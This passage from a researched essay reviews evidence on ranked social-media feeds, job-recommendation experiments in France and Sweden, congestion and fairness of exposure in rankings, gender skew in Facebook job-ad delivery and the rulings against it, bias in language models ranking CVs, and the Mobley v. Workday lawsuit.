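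The trap is a second problem for revealed preference, separate from impulse. In the two-selves model, the reflective self opens the app only if a visit beats the alternative. But the alternative gets worse when all her friends are on the app, so even a well-considered decision to open it doesn't show that the app has improved her life. A chronological feed could create the same trap, so the trap isn't evidence against ranking in particular, but it does weaken the argument that people who disliked the ranking would leave.

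### What users gain from ranked feeds

Even Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who think engagement is a poor guide to what people want, accept the standard argument that a chronological feed leaves people with too much to scroll through. Twitter's users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and a small improvement to every visit could add up.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Makarin and Mandile, 2025) concludes that causal research consistently finds social media harmful to mental health. But it also warns regulators that social media gives users a large consumer surplus, and that addiction explains only part of that surplus. People can reasonably accept slightly worse moods in return for news, entertainment and contact with friends, just as they accept the stress of an interesting job. The surplus is smaller than it looks, since some of what people would pay to keep an account is only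 to avoid being left out, but this is unlikely to account for the whole surplus.

The trials that changed only the ranking are the strongest evidence for the defence. They lasted weeks or months, studied adults, and could have missed serious harm to a small minority. Still, if ranking made the typical adult user miserable, these trials should have detected some sign of it.

### Teenagers

We can learn little about children from those results, because children may be worse at stopping and more easily hurt by comparisons. Much of the debate about children concerns screen time, which doesn't measure what a feed does. A study that records only hours would treat a girl who watches two hours of football videos a day on TikTok the same as one who watches two hours of dieting videos.

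The University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* describes interviews in which 27 British teenagers aged 14 to 19 showed researchers what TikTok and Instagram were recommending to them. The briefing argues that policy has concentrated on restricting access, removing harmful content and cutting screen time, and has neglected how recommender systems repeatedly show teenagers similar material. Interviews can show what this repetition is like for teenagers, but without a comparison group they can't establish how common it is or whether it damages anyone's mental health.

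Lawsuits have revealed some of the companies' own tests, though most of these concern access or screen time rather than the feed. In 2024, NPR reported on internal TikTok documents that were readable because of faulty redactions in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. TikTok had tested a tool that let teenagers limit their time on the app and found that it reduced their use by about a minute and a half a day, from nearly two hours. In another document, an employee who followed several accounts devoted to sadness reported falling into a "filter bubble" of negative videos within 20 minutes. This was one adult's experience, but a company could easily repeat the test with thousands of artificial accounts.

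In 2025 Reuters reported on filings in a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other companies. The filings describe Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. Like the academic deactivation trials, Project Mercury tested the platform as a whole, and it wasn't a study of minors.

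No experiment has randomly given some teenagers a ranked feed and others a chronological one, then followed their mental health for several months. Until one does, the case for restricting teenagers' use of social media is stronger than the case against ranking specifically. Makarin and Mandile suggest helping parents to coordinate, for example through school phone bans, so that no child is the only one without a phone, but a school ban would not change what the feed shows those children at home.

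## Job seekers: what recommended vacancies do

Most people who use a job board want to find work, and governments keep records of who has a job, so researchers can check whether a ranking helped users find work. It is hard to establish whether a feed does its users good, partly because nobody records whether they spent their time well.

A job list also differs from a feed because a click can lead to an application, which can take an evening. Most vacancies have only one place or a few, so most applications fail, and rejection hurts. A system that keeps recommending attractive jobs its users have no chance of getting may therefore harm them, even if they click on every one.

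### What a vacancy is worth to a job seeker

*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) builds these costs into a model of job search. Two numbers describe a vacancy for a given job seeker. U is how good the job would be for her, counting pay, hours, distance and whatever else she cares about, and p is the chance that the employer would hire her if she applied.

Applying costs her some effort, k. With probability p she gets the job, which is worth U. Otherwise she goes back to searching, which is worth V, and bears the pain of rejection, R. Leaving aside how long jobs last and how people value the future, applying beats moving on to the next vacancy if

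pU + (1 − p)(V − R) − k > V

which rearranges to

U > V − R + (k + R)/p

The right-hand side is her reservation utility, the least a job must offer to be worth applying for. It rises as p falls, because a job she is less likely to get must offer more to justify applying. The surplus, D, is U minus the reservation utility.

People also have private reasons for wanting a job that no system can see, such as a friend who works there. The model represents these by adding a random amount to D, and the job seeker applies if the total is above zero. A number s sets how much the random amount varies. The value of showing her the vacancy is then

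p × s × log(1 + exp(D/s))

where log is the natural logarithm. Everything after p is her average surplus, counting it as zero whenever she wouldn't apply. It is multiplied by p because she gains the surplus only if the employer says yes.

Suppose s is 1 and her reservation utility is 0.5/p. Here is how three vacancies compare:

| Vacancy | U | p | Reservation utility | D | Chance she applies | Value of showing it |
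|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a dream job | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.19 |
| B: a good job | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.49 |
| C: a bad job that is easy to get | −1 | 0.9 | 0.56 | −1.56 | 17% | 0.17 |

A system that ranks by appeal puts A first, and one that ranks by hiring chance puts C first. A system that predicts applications scores A and B equally, because the job seeker is equally likely to apply to either. But B is worth two and a half times as much to her as A, since she is two and a half times as likely to get it, and a system that ranks by benefit puts B first.

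A system could also rank by predicted hires, multiplying the chance that she applies by the chance that the employer then hires her. That gives 12 percent for A, 31 percent for B and 16 percent for C. B comes first again, but C now ranks above A, even though A is worth slightly more to her, because this ranking ignores how good each job would be for her.

This is the inversion problem again, since neither applications nor hires directly measure what benefits the job seeker. How much this matters depends on how often people apply. Bied and colleagues show that when applications are rare, the average surplus of those who apply is nearly the same for every vacancy, so ranking by predicted hires comes close to ranking by benefit. Applications are rare on real job boards. In the French experiments described below, fewer than one in a hundred recommendations led to an application.

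The model assumes that the job seeker knows her chances. If she wrongly thinks A would hire her half the time, she will apply when she shouldn't, and a system trained on her applications will learn to show her more jobs like A.

### Testing the rankings in France

Bied and colleagues tested five rankings of job vacancies with France Travail, the French public employment service, in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. They randomly assigned each of 102,314 job seekers to one ranking and emailed them in March 2022. Of these, 18,947 opened a list of ten recommended vacancies.

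One ranking scored vacancies by how well they matched the criteria job seekers gave when they registered, with occupation and skills making up two thirds of the score. Another ranked vacancies by the job seeker's chances of being hired, using a neural network trained on past hires. The two rankings differed widely. Among job seekers in transport and logistics, the vacancy ranked first for hiring chances came on average 2,027th by stated criteria, and the vacancy ranked first by stated criteria came 4,403rd for hiring chances.

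The other three rankings were hybrids that discarded the vacancies with the poorest hiring chances and sorted the rest by stated criteria. The hybrid that kept the half with the best hiring chances got the highest ratings and about 15 percent more clicks than ranking by stated criteria alone. This fits the model, in which people care about both how good a job is and whether they can get it.

In June 2023 the researchers ran a second experiment with 30,973 people. It included a ranking trained to predict applications and one designed to approximate the benefit ranking, which predicted hires partly from people's criteria and past applications. Both attracted about twice as many applications as the ranking by stated criteria.

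The experiments couldn't show whether any ranking helped people find work. Everyone received recommendations, and hires were extremely rare, with only three recorded in the first experiment. Bied and colleagues therefore estimated the chances of applying and of being hired from the data, and used their formula to value each list:

| Ranking | Average value of a recommended vacancy (× 10,000) |
|---|---|
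| Stated criteria | 0.32 |
| Past hires | 0.85 |
| Predicted applications | 1.12 |
| Approximation of benefit | 1.22 |
| Best possible under the formula | 1.35 |

Ranking by predicted applications achieved 83 percent of the best possible value, and ranking by an approximation of benefit achieved 91 percent. A job board that already ranks by applications would therefore gain only modestly by switching to benefit, while a board that ranks by stated criteria would gain much more by switching to either method.

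The poor result for stated criteria suggests that asking people what they want may not be enough to fix rankings. A job seeker can say which occupation and commute she would like, but her answer contains little information about which employers would hire her. The employment service also chose the weight of each criterion, so the ranking may not have reflected people's priorities well.

These values measure how close each list came to the model's ideal, so they are only as reliable as the model. The model passed one test, in which people were randomly assigned different mixes of vacancies and applied more both when a vacancy fitted their criteria better and when their chances were higher.

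### Sweden's national experiment

Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, tested whether recommendations raise employment against a comparison group that saw none. They worked with Platsbanken, Sweden's public job board, which carries almost all the country's vacancies.

The researchers' system recommended vacancies that people with similar click histories had viewed. It ran from April 2021 to March 2022 on a site with 1.9 million job seekers. A randomly chosen half of them saw personal suggestions at the bottom of the page. The researchers also randomly split 605,000 vacancies, so that half could appear as suggestions and the other half never did. The system compiled lists for everyone, including people who never saw them, so the researchers could compare similar matches between people and vacancies with and without the suggestion on the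 screen.

People who saw suggestions clicked on the suggested vacancies 44 percent more often and applied to them 31 percent more often. They clicked less on other vacancies, and their total number of applications didn't detectably change.

The suggestions raised employment slightly. Among about 245,000 registered job seekers, 60.5 percent of those without suggestions had some earnings in the following months. The suggestions raised this share by 0.4 percentage points, or 0.7 percent. A later version of the study, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, reports a 0.6 percent increase. CORDIS's *Direct Empirical Evidence on Labor Market Search Theories*, the project's report to its European Union funders, reports around 500 extra matches in a year. This is about what a 0.4-point increase would produce among the roughly 120,000 registered job seekers who saw suggestions.

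The later version also reports that recommending a vacancy made a person 5 percent more likely to work at that workplace, down from 10 percent in the 2023 version. The absolute effect is small because hardly anyone ends up at any particular workplace. If one person in a thousand would have worked there anyway, a 5 percent increase makes it 1.05 in a thousand. Some of those people would otherwise have found a job at another workplace on their list. When the researchers separated these moves from new employment in the 2023 version, the 10 percent increase shrank to a net gain of 2 percent.

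The suggestions showed job seekers some neglected vacancies. The suggested vacancies tended to be older and less popular than those people clicked on by themselves, and an older vacancy may be far down the ordinary search results. The later version found larger employment effects for relatively old vacancies, and for job seekers who were unemployed or had less education. This is some evidence that a recommender system can undo foreclosure in a job market, though the researchers had made this more likely by removing the most popular vacancies from the lists.

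### Emails, advice and encouragement

*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) tested directing job seekers to employers instead of vacancies. The study used La Bonne Boîte, a French public website that predicts which firms are about to hire, whether or not they have advertised. About 500,000 job seekers received emails with links to a few suitable firms, and another 300,000 formed a comparison group.

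The emails raised the short-term job-finding rate by 1 percent. They made recipients 18 percent more likely to be hired by a firm the email had recommended, and didn't affect hiring by firms outside the website's list.

Applications to recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to the average firm on the site. But only around 7 percent of the email's recipients applied to a recommended firm, about one percentage point more than would have without the email. Many recipients had probably found the firms already, since La Bonne Boîte was five years old and fairly popular.

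Advice about how to search has done no better. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues tested a French website that offered tips and suggested new occupations and places to look. They randomly selected some of the trial's 212,277 participants and encouraged them to use the site. Users took up some of the tips and made more use of public employment services, but Behaghel and colleagues report that the trial found no effect on employment. In an article published by the French economics school AMSE, the trial's researchers point out that earlier advice programmes with encouraging results had been designed for research. Researchers' involvement may have made the content of those programmes unusually good.

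A Swiss trial was more encouraging but much smaller. In *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) gave some of their about 1,250 participants recommendations based on previous jobs and others recommendations based on a skills assessment. Both tended to improve job finding. The skills assessment helped most when people had little experience or had been in a job that didn't suit them. The latter makes sense, because an unsuitable job is a poor guide to what someone should do next.

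A trial of this size can detect only large effects. If researchers split 1,250 people evenly into two groups and about half of each group finds work, the groups have to differ by around 5.5 percentage points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. That is much larger than the Swedish effect of 0.4 points.

The most recent French trial suggests that many job seekers need something other than a better list of vacancies. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, worked with 52,465 people registered at France Travail. They used earlier surveys to predict who was pessimistic, meaning who underestimated their chances of finding work, saw little point in searching harder and would accept low pay.

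Some participants got suggestions of occupations close to the one they wanted. Among people with accurate or favourable beliefs, the suggestions raised applications to posted vacancies by 11 percent and applications in the suggested occupations by 21 percent, but produced no measurable gain in employment. Pessimists largely ignored the suggested occupations, yet more of them found work, often on fixed-term contracts. They had sent more applications to employers on their own initiative, so the message seems to have prompted them to search without changing where they looked.

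Other pessimists got a message encouraging them to search more and aim for better-paid jobs in their usual occupation, with benchmarks for how much time to spend searching and what wage to expect. They searched for 0.9 hours more per week, and the lowest wage they would accept rose by 1.9 percent. Among those who had been searching little, the share who found work rose by 2.9 percentage points. Among those who had been willing to accept low wages, the share who got a job paying more than their original minimum rose by 5.3 percentage points.

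Subgroup results like these are usually less reliable than a trial's overall result, but they appeared where Crépon and colleagues had predicted them. The same information could harm other people. Crépon and colleagues cite a German trial by Altmann and others in which job seekers who were given a reference wage held out for higher pay and took longer to find work. The French message therefore went only to people whose expectations seemed too low.

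### Congestion

Congestion is the loss that occurs when a system sends too many people to the same few options. Suppose ten bus drivers live in a town where ten bus companies each need one driver. Company 1 has hired half of its past applicants, a higher share than any other company, so the system recommends it to all ten drivers. They all apply, and one gets the job. The other nine have each wasted an evening, and nine companies still have no driver.

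The system predicted a chance of 0.5 for each driver, but with ten applicants for one place the average chance is 0.1. With the reservation utility of 0.5/p from the earlier example, a job has to be worth 5 to justify applying at those odds, and even the dream job was worth only 3. Each recommendation looked right by itself, but making all of them was a mistake. Bied and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their model, which works out the best list for each person separately.

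An ordinary randomised trial can miss congestion altogether. Suppose 100 people compete for 50 jobs, and researchers give half the people excellent recommendations. Thirty of the 50 people with recommendations find work, and so do 20 of the 50 without. The trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points, but the same number of people would have found work without any recommendations. If everyone gets them, the advantage disappears.

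Behaghel and colleagues report a similar result in Denmark, where a trial by Altmann and others gave job seekers information about vacancies in their own and related occupations. Employment rose substantially among those who received it, but when most job seekers in an area received it, they displaced one another considerably.

The Swedish researchers looked for congestion in two ways. First, they found that people who saw no suggestions applied equally often to vacancies the system was suggesting to others and to vacancies it wasn't, but were 1.5 percent less likely to end up working in the suggested jobs, a small sign of extra competition. Second, they kept all vacancies in some local job markets out of the suggestions and compared these markets with ones where half the vacancies could be suggested. Vacancies that were never suggested seemed to get slightly fewer clicks and applications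 in markets where other vacancies were suggested, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

To avoid crowding, the Swedish system left out any vacancy with more than 200 clicks in the previous month, which removed about 15 percent of vacancies. A job board that recommended its most popular vacancies might get a very different result.

*Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2025) explains mathematically why personal recommendations can help when places are scarce. Suppose three people each take one of three jobs, and everyone agrees that the jobs are worth 3, 2 and 1. A public ranking helps whoever chooses first get the best job, but the average value is 2 however the jobs are assigned. Now suppose each job suits a different person especially well and is worth one extra point to that person. Recommendations that reveal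 these matches raise the average to 3 and reduce competition for the top job.

This works only to the extent that people differ. The ten bus drivers, for example, would all have received the same personal recommendation. Another limitation is that people in the base model choose in turn until each has one item, whereas employers can reject applicants or leave a job unfilled.

### Spreading applicants out

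One remedy is to choose everyone's recommendations together, as Behaghel and colleagues did for the French emails. They estimated how many people each firm was likely to hire, how much changing occupation would reduce an applicant's chances, and how quickly extra applications to the same firm would lose their value. They then calculated how often to recommend each firm to each person to maximize the expected number of hires across the whole group.

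The researchers also randomly varied how many job seekers the emails directed to each firm. Applications seemed to succeed less often at firms that received more of them, as congestion would produce, but so few people followed the recommendations that the estimate is imprecise.

Spreading job seekers out creates a conflict between the group's interests and the individual's. To fill all ten bus companies, the system has to send nine drivers somewhere other than Company 1, though any of them might prefer to try there first. A public employment service can defend this as a way to get more people into work, but it is still steering, and a driver who assumes that the list shows her best options is mistaken.

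Another possible remedy is to show people how many others have applied for a job and let them decide whether to apply. *The More You Know* describes an experiment with 2.3 million LinkedIn users, only some of whom could see this number. Seeing it made people 3.5 percent more likely to finish an application.

The information didn't put people off overall. Some may have expected more competition than there was. Others may have taken a high number as a sign that the job was worth having, much as Music Lab's visitors may have done with download counts. An average increase doesn't show whether applicants moved from crowded vacancies to quiet ones, which would relieve congestion. If a high number attracts people, it could make congestion worse.

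### Why applications change more than employment

Recommendations redirect applications more reliably than they raise employment. The Swedish figures help explain why, because the suggestions changed only a small part of people's searches. People without suggestions clicked on about 3.8 vacancies per day they visited the site, and only 0.12 of those clicks went to vacancies that would have been shown as suggestions. Showing the suggestions raised that 0.12 by 44 percent, or about 0.05 clicks, and people who saw them made about 0.04 fewer clicks elsewhere.

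The extra applications also tend to be less promising than the ones people would have sent anyway. The 2023 version of the Swedish study found a net gain of 2 percent in employment at recommended workplaces. The gain would have been about 3 percent if the additional applications had been as successful as the ones they replaced. Congestion accounted for very little of the difference.

In the French email trial, about one in 143 of the additional applications led to a job. Since the emails raised applications to recommended firms by about one percentage point, this implies roughly one extra hire for every 14,000 recommendations. Sending a recommendation costs almost nothing, so an employment service could reasonably decide to send them despite the tiny effect of each one.

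In Sweden, vacancies eligible to be recommended received about 2 percent more applications than ineligible ones, but firms with more eligible vacancies didn't detectably hire more people. Le Barbanchon and colleagues warn that their experiment may have been unable to detect an effect on firms, because most firms had both kinds.

All of these interventions were gentle, such as an email or a box at the bottom of a page, and people could easily keep searching as before. A job board that put its recommendations at the top would probably steer applications much more strongly. Whether this also raised employment would depend on how well the board spread its users across employers, because stronger steering also makes it easier to send everyone to Company 1.

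## Unequal exposure: who is shown which jobs, and who is shown to employers

A job board can help more people into work and still show the better vacancies mainly to men. The average effects in the Swedish and French trials wouldn't reveal this. Rankings also steer both job seekers, who look through ranked vacancies, and employers, who look through ranked job seekers. A woman can therefore miss out on a job because she never saw the vacancy or because the employer never saw her.

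Equality of opportunity in hiring usually means that people who would do a job equally well have the same chance of getting it. Rankings distribute exposure rather than jobs, so for them it means that equally suitable people can expect equal exposure, whatever their sex or race. This standard is harder to apply to people who are almost equally suitable.

### Six candidates and three standards

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six applicants for a software job. Each applicant's score is the share of employers who would find them suitable. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A system that sorts by score puts the men in the first three places.

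To estimate how much attention each place gets, they use a common formula:

exposure of a place = 1 / log₂(1 + place)

First place gets 1, second 0.63, third 0.50 and sixth 0.36. The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. An average difference of 0.03 in score has become a 45 percent difference in exposure. (Singh and Joachims put it at 30 percent, but their formula gives 45.)

Whether this is unfair depends on the standard. One standard requires the same average exposure for both groups. A second makes exposure proportional to merit, so a group with scores 4 percent higher gets 4 percent more exposure. A third, equal outcomes, requires both groups to attract the same number of interested employers, which means giving slightly more exposure to the group with lower scores.

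| Rule | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by score | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Equal exposure | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Equal outcomes | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The three standards nearly agree here, and all of them reject sorting by score.

No single order gives both groups equal exposure, because whichever group holds first place comes out ahead. But the system can show different orders to different employers. If half of them see men and women alternating with a man on top, and the other half see the same pattern with a woman on top, both groups get equal exposure on average. Employers lose very little, since the expected number of suitable candidates each one notices falls from 2.58 to 2.57. Singh and Joachims give a general method for finding such mixtures. It calculates how often each candidate should appear in each place,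 then picks an order at random for each search.

The standards lead to different rankings when scores differ a lot. Suppose the women scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Equal exposure would still require alternating the two groups, so every second candidate would be unsuitable. Exposure in proportion to merit would require a ratio of about 40 to 1 between the groups' exposure. A ranking with six places can't produce a ratio above 1.8 to 1, so sorting by score would be the closest the system could get.

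Equal exposure for groups can also be unfair to individuals. In the two alternating orders, the best woman (0.77) gets an average exposure of 0.82, while the third man (0.78) gets 0.37. That violates a weaker standard called meritocratic fairness, under which a less qualified candidate never has a better chance than a more qualified one. Sorting by score meets this standard. However, *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) points out that meritocratic fairness permits runaway popularity, in which the leader gets nearly all the exposure. The paper's own standard gives comparable exposure to people of comparable merit. Rotating all six applicants through all six places would roughly meet that standard, and employers would notice about 0.8 percent fewer suitable candidates. For candidates with scores this close, rotation seems the best of these options.

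*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that some definitions of fairness leave merit out. Any standard that uses merit needs a way to measure it, and the scores may be biased. Singh and Joachims mention in a footnote that the women's small disadvantage could come from 3 percent of employers being prejudiced. If so, a woman as good as the man who scores 0.80 would score 0.78, and a system that treats scores as merit would reproduce the employers' prejudice.

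Scores can also be less certain for one group, perhaps because the system has seen fewer people like them. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) gives an example in which two groups are each expected to contain three qualified people, but the highest scores are 0.7 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Filling a shortlist of four by score takes everyone from A, which includes 93 percent of A's expected number of qualified people and none of B's. Taking two from each group includes 47 percent of A's and 33 percent of B's, but the employer can then expect 2.4 qualified people on the shortlist instead of 2.8.

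### Job advertisements that find their own audience

An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see the advertisement. Facebook's auction then selects which of those people see it, based on bids and predicted reactions. In 2019 Ali and colleagues bought advertisements for several kinds of work, using the same audience settings for all of them and not targeting by gender or race. The audience for lumber jobs was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, while the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female and the audience for jobs at taxi companies was 75 percent Black.

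They also tested whether viewers' reactions to the advertisements were the cause. They made some pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Facebook still showed stereotypically male pictures mostly to men and stereotypically female ones mostly to women. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been predicting who would be interested.

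The lumber result might still reflect qualifications, since more men than women have worked in forestry. A platform could use this as a legal defence, so Imana and colleagues (*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, 2021) compared pairs of advertisements for the same kind of job at companies with different workforces. Domino's and Instacart both need delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's include many more women. The two jobs require similar qualifications, so a difference in qualifications between men and women should affect both advertisements equally. On Facebook, the audiences still differed by sex in the same direction as the workforces. They found no such difference on LinkedIn, which suggests that a large platform can deliver job advertisements without it.

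A system can show a job advertisement to more men than women without relying on any assumption about women and work. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, and over 20 percent more men than women saw it, though women who saw it were at least as likely to click. The gap arose because other advertisers especially want to reach young women and bid up the price of doing so. If a view by a woman costs 12 cents and a view by a man costs 8, then $120 buys 1,000 views by women or 1,500 by men, and a system set to get the most views for the money will show the advertisement mostly to men. A cosmetics shop can thus crowd out a job advertisement without either advertiser knowing.

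An employer who notices that the ad auction is leaving out women can't easily correct this. Meta, which owns Facebook, doesn't let employers target job advertisements by gender, according to a company statement quoted in MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The rule stops employers from excluding women, but also from paying extra to reach them.

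### The Dutch and French rulings

Global Witness, a campaign organisation, ran a similar test in several countries in 2022 and 2023, advertising real vacancies on Facebook with neutral words and pictures. According to MediaLaws, men made up 90.9 percent of the audience for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6 percent of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. Women's rights groups in the Netherlands and France used the results to file complaints.

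The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary was indirectly discriminating by sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, so the complainants didn't need to prove intent. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules*, an account by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains that the figures created a presumption of discrimination that Meta failed to refute. The Institute also held that Meta must monitor its system for stereotyping and counteract it.

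In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026), Berty Bannor, a lawyer at one of the groups that complained, recalls Meta admitting at the hearing that its system used data on gender, along with age, interests and location. The complainants had also found differences by age, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Meta maintained throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

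France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. In the French test, 94 percent of those who saw a childcare job were women and 85 percent of those who saw a pilot's job were men. The watchdog reasoned that both sexes lose opportunities this way, but women may lose more if the jobs they don't see pay better. It gave Meta three months to act.

Neither ruling is binding. Meta rejected the French one within a month, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The deadline passed in January 2026, and the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), published that April, covers the case only up to the recommendation. The office can still order a company to comply and, if it doesn't, publish a report naming it, but it can't impose a fine.

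Meta has shown that it can change how it delivers these advertisements. After settling with the US Justice Department over housing, it built a system that compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, and corrects differences in sex and estimated race. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that Meta made such changes in the United States but not worldwide.

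### Identical profiles on job boards

Job boards also use their data about a person to choose which vacancies to recommend, without an advertising auction. On four Chinese job boards, Zhang and Kuhn (2024) created pairs of fictitious job seekers who differed only in gender. Most of the relevant evidence comes from the vacancies that a board recommended to only one of the pair.

The vacancies recommended only to women advertised lower wages, asked for less experience and came from smaller firms, but these differences were modest. The vacancies differed much more in wording, with those recommended only to women containing 0.58 standard deviations more stereotypically female language.

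Zhang and Kuhn traced the gaps mainly to software that matched users' declared gender with the text of the vacancy. Recommendations based on similar users' behaviour contributed little, as did recruiters' reactions to the profiles. A job board could therefore remove much of the gap by no longer using gender as an input. This might not work on a board with long click histories, from which software can often infer a person's sex. The results also come from China, where employers long stated in their advertisements whether they wanted a man or a woman.

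### The objection that the system mirrors clicks

Platforms defend skewed delivery by saying that advertisers want to reach the people most likely to click. By this reasoning, if fewer women click on ads for mechanic jobs, showing them fewer of those ads saves everyone time, and society, not the ranking, causes the difference.

Even when a system correctly predicts that more men than women are interested in a job, ranking usually exaggerates the difference. Suppose 3 in 100 men and 2 in 100 women would click on an advertisement for a mechanic's job. The employer has paid for 1,000 views, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online. A system that picks the people most likely to click will show the advertisement only to the men. The 20 women who would have clicked, 40 percent of everyone interested, would not see it.

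The factual part of the objection, that users' own behaviour explains the skew, is harder to settle. The studies differ in how well they can answer it:

| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Count who sees each advertisement (Global Witness) | The advertiser's choice of audience | Interest, qualifications and cost |
| Hide the picture from people but not from software (Ali and colleagues) | Viewers' reactions to that picture | Whether the software learned from earlier viewers' clicks |
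| Compare similar jobs at different firms (Imana and colleagues) | Qualifications | Whether women prefer one of the firms |
| Measure clicks as well as views (Lambrecht and Tucker) | Lower interest among the women who saw the advertisement | Interest among the women who didn't |
| Create identical new profiles (Zhang and Kuhn) | The person's own history and qualifications | Whether the software reflects other women's behaviour |

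The identical profiles come closest to answering the objection for an individual. A new user has no clicks to mirror, so if her list differs from a man's, the difference must come from her sex. At most, the board reflects what other women do. A woman who trained as a mechanic and has just registered then gets the vacancies suited to an average woman, which equality law is meant to prevent.

A better design would require the platform's help. The platform could show a sample of vacancies to randomly chosen men and women, ignoring its predictions, and record who clicks and applies. That would measure interest without the influence of the ranking. If the ordinary system's audience were more skewed by gender than interest was, the difference would be due to the system. In the mechanic example, a 40 percent female audience would fairly reflect interest, and many people would accept that even though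 it isn't half.

### Which candidates recruiters see

Recruiters also search for people who haven't applied. They type in a job title and skills, and a site such as LinkedIn returns a ranked list that can run to thousands of names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that ordinary bias tests work badly on these lists because they check whether the software accepts or rejects each candidate. A ranking places some people where recruiters seldom look without rejecting anyone, so a test has to measure exposure. A ranking can also be accurate overall while consistently placing one group lower.

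LinkedIn introduced a partial remedy, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi described in 2019. The system counts the men and women who match a search and tries to keep the same proportions at every point in the list. If 40 percent of the matching candidates are women, the first five results should include at least two women and the first ten at least four. The system fills the list from the top, normally taking the highest-scoring candidate left. If a group is about to fall below its share, the system instead takes the highest-scoring remaining member of that group.

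When LinkedIn tested the method on some users of its recruiter search, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no measurable harm to the company's business results. LinkedIn then adopted it for all users. This suggests that recruiters lose little, but it doesn't show that more women got jobs.

Representative results also fall short of equal exposure. For Singh and Joachims's six applicants, LinkedIn's method would alternate men and women, always starting with a man because the top-scoring applicant is a man. The men would have an average exposure of 0.63 and the women 0.47, which is a quarter less. The method also takes the pool of matching candidates as given. A recruiter who requires ten years of unbroken employment excludes many mothers before the software counts the men and women in the pool.

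### Language models that rank CVs

Employers increasingly use language models to score or rank applications. Researchers test these models by giving them the same CV under different names. An and colleagues (2025) did this with about 361,000 randomised CVs and five models. The models tended to score women higher than comparable men, and Black men lower than comparable white men. An and colleagues estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

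Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. The names were swapped between trials so that neither sex had better qualifications. All 22 models chose women more often across 70 occupations. When the models rated each CV separately, the women's advantage was negligible. Singh and Joachims's example would predict this, because a tiny difference in score is enough to determine who comes first.

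Most of the models also favoured the candidate listed first in the request. An employer can reduce this position effect by repeating each comparison in the opposite order.

Whether hiring software favours men or women depends on the model, the group and the form of the question, so these results don't support a general claim in either direction. Companies have also since replaced the models that both studies tested. An employer would have to test its own system on its own vacancies, and test it again after each update.

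Vendors often answer that a person makes the final decision. Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this gives by asking 528 people to choose candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them in up to 90 percent of cases. Real recruiters may take more care, since the candidates in the study were fictitious and the choices had no consequences, but they also have more applications to get through.

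### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering who is responsible when an employer uses another company's ranking software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its system discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims against the company.

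More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to split it into individual cases, and opposed further group claims over race, sex, age and disability that could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case concerns three features: one compares a CV with a vacancy, one measures how well an application fits, and one shows recruiters past applicants. Workday says each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

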